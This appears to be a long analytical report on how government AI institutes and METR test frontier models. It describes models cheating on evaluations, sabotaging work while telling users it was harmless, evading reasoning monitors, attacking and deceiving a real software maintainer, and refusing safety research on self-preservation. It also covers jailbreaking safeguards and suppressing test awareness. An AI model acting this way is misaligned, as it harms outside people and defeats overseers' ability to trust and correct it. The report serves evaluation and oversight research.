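A developer can object that a helpful-only model differs from the released one in more than its refusals. Developers teach a model to refuse in the same late stage of training in which it learns to follow instructions, use tools and admit uncertainty, so leaving out the refusal training can affect those other behaviors. The developer may also have made the helpful-only version from an earlier checkpoint or spent less effort refining it.

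A helpful-only model's score could be too low or too high. A less polished helpful-only model may fail at long tasks that the released model can finish, which would lead the institute to underestimate the danger. Or the safeguards may have weakened some of the released model's abilities, as one unlearning method did in experiments by Che and colleagues. The helpful-only score would then overstate what even an attacker who got past every refusal could do with the released model.

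An institute can partly check whether the helpful-only model is as capable as the released one by giving both harmless tasks that need similar skills and that neither has a reason to refuse. If the released model completes 70% of them and the helpful-only model 69%, most of a large gap on the harmful tasks probably comes from refusals. If the helpful-only model completes only 58%, its score on the harmful tasks probably underestimates what the released model is capable of. The check is imperfect because two models can be equally good at ordinary chemistry but differ on one dangerous procedure.

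The objection is more serious when an institute is testing how a model behaves without being asked to do harm. The training that teaches a model to refuse may also teach it to stay within its instructions. If a helpful-only model breaks into a system outside the test, the missing training could be the reason, and the released model might not do it. In these tests, switching off only the classifiers shows more accurately how the released model will behave.

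### What developers have supplied

NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, but it gave no number and named no models. "Reduced" could mean anything from a looser filter to almost no protection. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can have developers' filters disabled. Developers also run models without safeguards in their own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes removing release safeguards as standard for cyber evaluations.

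Institutes need a different kind of help to test safeguards. In 2025, both institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in protected systems, and the companies gave them unpublished information about the safeguards. A tester who knows how the layers fit together can tell which one stopped an attack and can spend a short testing period on the weakest. This knowledge also makes the test harsher than an outsider's attack. That is reasonable because outsiders can keep trying for months after release, but an institute's success doesn't show how quickly an ordinary criminal would succeed.

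OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of these projects. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and learned how the system was built. It then tested the released version and found two previously unreported security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could use in that session and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

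CAISI at first believed the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, it would have falsely reassured OpenAI about flaws it had already found. OpenAI credits quick exchanges with the testers for resolving vulnerabilities of this kind, and says joint red-teaming with the institutes also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse.

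This feedback worked because it was specific and went to people who could change the product. However, the account comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to publish a success, and one well-documented case doesn't show how often developers act on what the institutes report.

### Universal jailbreaks

By late 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time its red-teamers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours across several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement applied to certain categories of malicious request and that safeguards varied a good deal between models. A product that is hard to misuse for biology can therefore still be easy to misuse for something else.

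Experts needed several hours with the methods they had. Most criminals lack those skills, and developers can close the accounts of people who keep trying. But only one person has to find a jailbreak before others can copy it, and methods improve. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took an expert a day to break in 2025 may take much less of an expert's time once a program does the searching.

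The finding supports fairly strong advice to developers and ministers not to rely on safeguards alone when the underlying model is dangerous. Tests without safeguards are still needed to determine how dangerous the model is.

### The July 2026 incident

Such tests are risky because a model with fewer restraints may do real damage. In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

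On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. One of the models was trying to get malicious code into a real, public software project, and had tried to deceive the person who maintained it. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour. Its review then found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
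|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged, however, that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

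UK AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, and the models did not break out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separated them from the institute's other systems. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had not told the models what they must not do on the internet, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend). It was also not monitoring the runs as they happened, and general security monitoring detected the activity three days after it began.

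Switching off the classifiers was therefore only part of the cause. The institute did not run the same test with them on, so it is hard to say how large a part. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, a test with those systems running would have protected the maintainer, but it might have shown less of what the model does when they fail.

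As UK AISI stresses, these test conditions do not reflect how the public gets frontier models. But Mythos 5 was never a model for the general public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic offers it by invitation for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its widely available counterpart. The absence of classifiers was therefore realistic for those customers.

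A government body found the activity, reported it and took part of the blame, so a publicity stunt doesn't fit this case well as an explanation. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether this incident and similar ones at the developers were staged to show off powerful models. UK AISI was not the only tester to have trouble. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models, accidentally connected to the internet, got into real outside systems during cyber evaluations, and OpenAI's models attacked the software platform Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards.

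### The October follow-up

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 had understood that its actions affected real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this for UK AISI by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm.

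The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The Indian Express reports that the researchers repeatedly changed the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model's mistakes all let it continue, and it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. The institute calls this motivated reasoning.

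This weakens the most natural defence of the model, that it thought it was playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But these were replays in an artificial setting, so some doubt remains about what the model believed.

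Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started when the run had already gone wrong, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often the model attacks people. In the original test, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included no unsanctioned action.

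XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are quicker to recognise a test. The answer matters to anyone relying on the improvement, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test cannot be relied on in use. UK AISI also lacked access to the newest version for a time. The Indian Express reported that, in a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

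### The simulations of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI used what it had learned from past incidents to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release. The institute again had the cyber classifiers switched off, but this time it simulated the internet so the model could not reach anybody. It wanted to see whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack against targets outside its task. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

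Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed one after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human user might have refused, but customers increasingly leave agents to work unattended, and those agents may get no better answer than Astra did.

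These figures measure what the model tends to do unasked when one layer of protection is missing. They do not show how often the released product would do the same. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the released rate depends on how many attempts they miss. For example, the share of runs ending in an attack would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5% if the safeguards missed one attempt in 20, and to about 0.03% if they missed one in 1,000.

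The rates also come from one kind of scenario, which UK AISI built with earlier failures in mind. Most customers never give a model a hacking task, so Astra's rate of almost a third for attacking outsiders doesn't apply to its work in general. The institute names simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt.

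The comparison between the models is probably more reliable than either rate because both models took the same test, but if Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing a simulation, that could explain some of the gap. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its own evaluations. Both findings can be correct, since a model may break fewer rules across a wide range of situations and still do worse in one dangerous situation. The institute's result is useful to OpenAI mainly as a warning about where to look for problems and how much depends on the classifiers working.

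### Security changes and the price of realism

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its testing about two months later. By then it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, supported the work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests before the incident and no longer is.

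Because of the pause, the institute lost two months of its riskiest cyber testing while models were improving fast. The new controls also have a lasting drawback, since real attackers have the open internet and a model tested without it may score lower than it would if they used it. A simulated internet avoids the danger to outsiders but gives the model more chances to notice that the environment isn't real. Under the new controls, the institute can still test models with the developers' safeguards off, as long as it contains them better.

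In December 2026, UK AISI published the results of such a test. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With safeguards disabled and no internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168.

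UK AISI regards this as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities and says larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve the result. In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences, including that no security staff responded to the intrusion and that a set-up error let the models start closer to their target than the institute intended. Someone using the public versions would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, as the institute notes in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

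The NCSC cited the result when it told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC's advice is relevant even though nobody can buy the models in the form tested, because OpenAI's safeguards protect only OpenAI's models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, and UK AISI found in an earlier comparison that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

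## Reading the model's reasoning

UK AISI could read some of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, so it knew that the model sometimes guessed that a reply was automated. Most frontier models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this as training models to "think out loud". The resulting text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

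A raw trace is everything the model wrote while working out its answer. Customers often see only a summary of it, which can leave out a remark such as "this may be a test" simply because the remark had little to do with the customer's question. Some testers get no readable trace, only the answer and, if the model used tools, a record of its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed.

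Charnock and colleagues classify access to raw reasoning traces as black-box access. It is one of the easier kinds for a developer to provide, since the text already exists, and it can change how a tester interprets a result.

### Telling refusal from inability

When an institute asks a model to find a security flaw in a program, the model may return a short, vague answer. The raw trace might show that the model searched for the flaw and found nothing, or that it found the flaw but kept its answer vague because it classified the request as dangerous. In the second case, the model has the ability, and the institute should tell the developer that only refusal training keeps users from getting the answer.

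Traces can also reveal that a model nearly refused a task, even when its answer shows no sign of hesitation. When UK AISI asked a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 to help with AI research, the model sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking and did the work.

### How much can turn on cheating

A model can pass a test by exploiting a fault in it or breaking its rules. A measurement by METR (2026) shows how much this can distort a result. METR is a nonprofit research group, not a government body. Companies give it access to their models and free use of them, but it takes no payment for evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

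METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model is estimated to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the raw traces. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

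The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

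A tester who missed the cheating would have unknowingly arrived at the figure in the bottom row, and might have told a minister that the model could do work that takes a person nearly seven working weeks. Records of the model's actions would have exposed some of the cheating even without the traces. METR doesn't separate the cases it found in those records from the cases it found in the traces, so nobody can work out from its figures how large the error would have been if the traces had been withheld.

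METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

UK AISI reported the same problem a month later in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), which examined its hidden-string cyber tests. These tests set rules on how a model may reach the answer. A language-model monitor read each run and marked any action that was out of scope or against the rules. All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

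The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. UK AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt failed, but UK AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

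More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI takes this as a sign that the details of a model's training matter more than raw ability. The institute checks transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures. This assurance is reasonable, though the institute's records would not include cheating that nobody noticed. Checking by hand also takes time, and there is little of it before a release. CAISI, the American center, has the same worry about its old results and built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating.

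### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it would do harm if it had the chance, because a model that recognises the test may behave well until it is over. It matters less in tests of ability, since a model that knows it is being tested can still show that it can, for example, break into a network.

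The effect can be strong. Suppose a model would sabotage one in ten real research tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises 95% of tests. Sabotage will then appear in only 0.5% of test runs. A tester who does 300 independent runs has a 22% chance of seeing no sabotage, although a company using the model for 300 real tasks should expect about 30 cases.

A test's environment can give it away, for example when a user writes oddly or a tool returns implausible results. UK AISI learned how much an environment can reveal when it placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, UK AISI reported, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

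The task itself can also make a model suspect a test. A model given the chance to weaken its successor's safety training may be suspicious however convincing its surroundings are, because few real users ask for such a thing. Better simulation can make the environment more realistic, but it can't do much about suspicion caused by the task.

A model sometimes writes in its raw trace that it suspects it is being watched. The institute can then set that run aside or give it less weight. If the institute sees only answers and actions, it cannot tell whether a well-behaved model knew it was being watched. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

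### UK AISI's sabotage tests

UK AISI has tried to measure behaviour and awareness together. In November 2025 it published *Investigating models for misalignment*, on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and adds OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute had full traces for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5.

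The tests placed each model as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research, for example by doing a task badly in a way that would protect its own values. A second model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and generated the tool outputs. If the tested model refused or said it was being tested, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try another approach. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the work would alter the tested model, and whether that model worked alone or with a user.

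The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and all were false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused openly to help with research they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's attempts at self-preservation. These refusals are not sabotage, since the user knows about them, but they give the tester less evidence of what the model would have done if it had accepted.

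To check whether the simulation was realistic, the team used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It ran similar tasks through the simulation and asked the Claude models to pick which of two transcripts came from a test. Even the best model, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The simulated environment was therefore largely realistic, but the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and they often gave the sensitive subject as their reason.

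The researchers also counted how often models brought up the possibility of a test without anyone asking:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot | 12.7% | 17.1% |

The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but the team couldn't read its traces, and GPT-5 wrote little other text while using tools. Souly and colleagues make clear that the zero therefore reflects UK AISI's limited access more than whether GPT-5 suspected anything.

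The percentages for the Claude models also need careful interpretation, because a model may mention a possible test and then carry on as if the situation were real, or recognise a test and never mention it. The lower figure for Opus 4.5 could mean that it was less suspicious than Sonnet 4.5, or only that it wrote down its suspicions less often. When the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use in some settings, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

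### The April 2026 update

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) extended the tests to 297 scenarios and covered pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model started sabotage on its own. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had also almost stopped refusing.

A new test put each model in the middle of a sabotage attempt that was already under way. A separate model wrote the earlier reasoning and actions, and the tested model had to continue from there. It could correct the problem and tell the user about it, or carry on. For cases where a model carried on and the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, the researchers compared its own reasoning with what it told the user:

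| Model | Share of cases in which it continued the sabotage | Where it continued, share with reasoning at odds with what it told the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | No cases |

The right-hand column shows most clearly what an institute gains from reasoning text. In a mismatch, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. A tester with only the output would have seen the harmless presentation and had to find the sabotage in the work itself. The 65% comes from a small number of cases, and UK AISI doesn't know what causes it.

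The situation was also artificial because the tested model inherited a plot it had not begun. A similar situation could arise at a company where one model takes over another's unfinished work, but UK AISI considers this evidence less direct than its tests of unprompted sabotage. All the models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, so the clean results on unprompted sabotage are encouraging but fairly weak evidence of how models behave when they can tell that nobody is checking.

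### Suppressing the awareness

A tester can try to suppress the model's recognition of a test instead of making the test more realistic. Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't work, because a model that suspects a test has good reason to doubt the claim. Deleting the sentence that expresses suspicion from the trace doesn't work reliably either, because the model may recognise the test without writing that it has.

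The tester therefore has to work on the activations. The tester records them while the model reads material it classifies as a test and material it classifies as real use. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction associated with being tested. The tester then runs the sabotage scenario again, subtracting that direction at each step. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended in part on detecting the test.

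An institute needs white-box access to find out what a model would do without its suspicions. Even a complete set of raw reasoning traces lets it count only the suspicions the model writes down.

The method can also mislead. The direction may carry other information, such as that the situation is dangerous, so removing it might make the model careless for reasons unrelated to the test. Researchers can compare this with subtracting a random direction of the same size. If that also worsens behaviour, it would suggest that the subtraction merely damaged the model.

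### What traces leave out

A trace is text the model produces, and it may not include what drove the answer. In UK AISI's cheating study, models often cheated without any reasoning about it in the trace. Opus 4.7, which determines how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote anything before the actions the monitor marked as cheating. Sometimes a trace did consider whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

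Asking the models afterwards was no substitute for reading their reasoning. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules, which makes their answers even harder to use.

METR has evidence that traces are more dependable when the task is hard. In a study described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR gave models questions that they could answer only by using a clue. If a model had to reason in text to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. The trace may not show the use of a clue that requires no written reasoning.

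An institute that finds nothing alarming in a model's reasoning traces has better evidence against a complicated plot than against a simple bad act. Planning to deceive a company over weeks probably takes a good deal of written reasoning, at least for the models METR studied, but leaving one check out of a safety test may take none.

### Traces that become harder to read

Developers don't fully control whether reasoning traces stay informative, and some of their decisions make that less likely. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues described readable reasoning as a safety opportunity that might not last and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the paper.

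UK AISI returned to the question in May 2026 with *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) judged that the reasoning trace was the most informative signal available for monitoring models, and that it was under significant pressure. They drew on interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, academia and non-profit organisations, and found more than twenty ways oversight of AI could get worse. They also judged that methods based on a model's internals were not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

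Experts surveyed in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether latent reasoning, a design in which a model reasons in its internal state instead of in text, will replace written reasoning. In that worst case, one of the best sources of evidence would disappear. Because the report is a survey of informed opinion, its list of things to watch is more useful than any forecast.

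A concrete case emerged within four months. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) described a technique in GPT-6 Astra called recurrent depth, which leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the first report about the technique had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use.

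OpenAI nonetheless volunteered in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Astra's system card, the safety document released with it, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI had earlier presented the opposite finding as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

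OpenAI gives fair reasons to doubt the most alarming interpretation. Astra evaded the monitors mostly when OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI therefore suspects that evasion is largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's result with the clues.

A test that relies on traces is less sensitive even if the model never tries to evade anyone. An institute with Astra's raw traces has the same formal access as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can probably learn less from them. Agreements that promise "access to reasoning" will not show this difference.

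Training can also make a reasoning trace less reliable. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without saying so. METR credited OpenAI for refraining from this kind of training. It also found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices crude cheating would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

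That argument is uncomfortable because it makes bad behaviour reassuring and good behaviour worrying. It makes sense only if evidence other than behaviour can settle which explanation is right. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't settle this, because the tester would need deep access to the company's own systems. Embedded evaluators might get that access, including to training records.

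### Why developers withhold raw traces

Raw traces include worked solutions, so competitors who collected enough of them could train their own models to reason the same way without paying for the research that produced the ability. Summarizing or hiding the traces makes this harder.

Traces can also contain information that the final answer leaves out for good reason. A model might work through part of a dangerous procedure before refusing. If customers could read the trace, the refusal would do little to keep that information from them.

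There is also a safety argument for keeping traces private. A company whose customers read every trace has a reason to make the traces polite and on-message, and the obvious way to do that is to train on them. This training would make the traces less useful to testers. A developer that keeps traces private can leave them as they are.

These are good reasons not to publish raw traces, but weaker reasons to withhold them from an institute. An institute under a confidentiality agreement has no product to build from them, and UK AISI already handles helpful-only models, which can do more damage than a trace. The argument about polite traces even supports giving testers private access over giving customers open access. The strongest remaining concern is a leak, and keeping the traces on the developer's servers would make one less likely.

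The restriction is more understandable between rivals. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025 as part of an agreed exchange, but it could not run the evaluations that required the models' private reasoning text.

### What testers have received

UK AISI's own reports show that access to reasoning has varied by developer and by model. METR's evaluations offer a comparison outside government:

| Tester | Model | Access to reasoning |
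|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | GPT-5 | Enough for an AI system to review the model's reasoning |
| UK AISI, sabotage tests of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 snapshot | Full traces |
| UK AISI, same tests | GPT-5 | None |
| UK AISI, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Enough to compare reasoning with output |
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw traces |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Less than full access |
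| UK AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview | Raw traces |

Anthropic's models appear with full reasoning earlier than OpenAI's do, and OpenAI seems to have become more open to UK AISI with GPT-5.6 Sol. The record is small, and each row covers only one set of tests. UK AISI may have had GPT-5's reasoning in another test that it did not publish. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, which leaves outsiders with even less evidence.

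The two rows for GPT-5 show that METR, a nonprofit, had access that a government institute lacked when it tested the same model. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release and used an AI system to review the reasoning. The review turned up many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging, which would have been hard to support from the model's answers alone.

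METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters that an outside tester can't observe. The answers made METR more confident that neither its capability measurements nor its review of the reasoning was misleading. OpenAI also attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Based on all this, METR judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create a danger through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. METR restated this judgment in its report on a later OpenAI model.

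An attestation takes the developer little effort and reveals no secrets, and a company that signed a false one would have a lot to lose if the falsehood were discovered. But METR had to take the attestation on trust. "Did not contradict" is also weaker than "confirmed", since a company that never ran a comparable test could truthfully say the same.

METR gave up some independence in exchange for access. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Excerpts from reasoning traces can still become public. UK AISI's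 report on cheating quotes the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, including passages in which the models considered whether to cheat.

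## How long the institutes get to test

An institute's testing window runs from its first access to a model until the last date on which its findings can still affect the release. Raw reasoning traces are of little use if testers don't have time to read them, and fine-tuning access and helpful-only models take days to use well.

### Where the days go

The work in a testing window has seven parts. The table gives illustrative times for each part in two hypothetical windows, one of five business days and one of 20. In practice, some of the work overlaps.

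| Part of the work | Days out of 5 | Days out of 20 | What goes wrong if it is too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 1 | 1 | A faulty tool makes the model look weak |
| First automated runs | 2 | 3 | Whole subjects go untested |
| Elicitation | 0 | 6 | The score falls short of what the model can do |
| Repeats | 0 | 3 | Luck decides the result |
| Checking transcripts | ½ | 3 | Refusals, faults and cheating distort the score |
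| Writing findings | ½ | 1 | The developer can't tell what to fix |
| Developer's response | 1 | 3 | The model ships with the problem |

Preregistration saves the UK AI Security Institute days of this work, but it can't cover elicitation. According to the institute's early lessons, its advance plans left out the final prompts, tool set-ups and model settings because staff tune these once they have access to the model.

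When time is short, evaluators usually drop elicitation and repeats first, so they lose mostly the work that would have made the test more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools around the model or rerun tests that failed. They find little beyond the obvious weaknesses. They still do the first automated runs because without them they would have nothing to report.

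Testers can also skimp on checking transcripts without anyone outside noticing. A UK AISI case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, and many from the institute's automated tests run to dozens of pages. If the average were 20 pages, the study would have covered about 128,000 pages. It found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. UK AISI has since released Transect, a program that helps staff follow an agent's work and decide what to read closely, though people still have to judge what a strange passage means.

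The developer needs the last few days of the testing period to fix what the institute finds. Adjusting a filter may take a day or two, but retraining a model takes longer and produces a new version, which then needs its own test.

### The windows on record

Few exact figures are public. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on a joint British and American test in 2024, refers to "a limited period of pre-deployment access". Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, but elsewhere in the same paper they give one week for outside evaluators of both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's staff used several snapshots of the model during late-stage training, so testable versions existed before the final one.

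The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a much longer standard. As Charnock and colleagues read it, developers that sign the Code should give outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They found no developer that appeared to have given more than 20. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can enforce the Code. The American executive order's maximum of 30 days comes to 20 to 22 business days, about the same as the European minimum.

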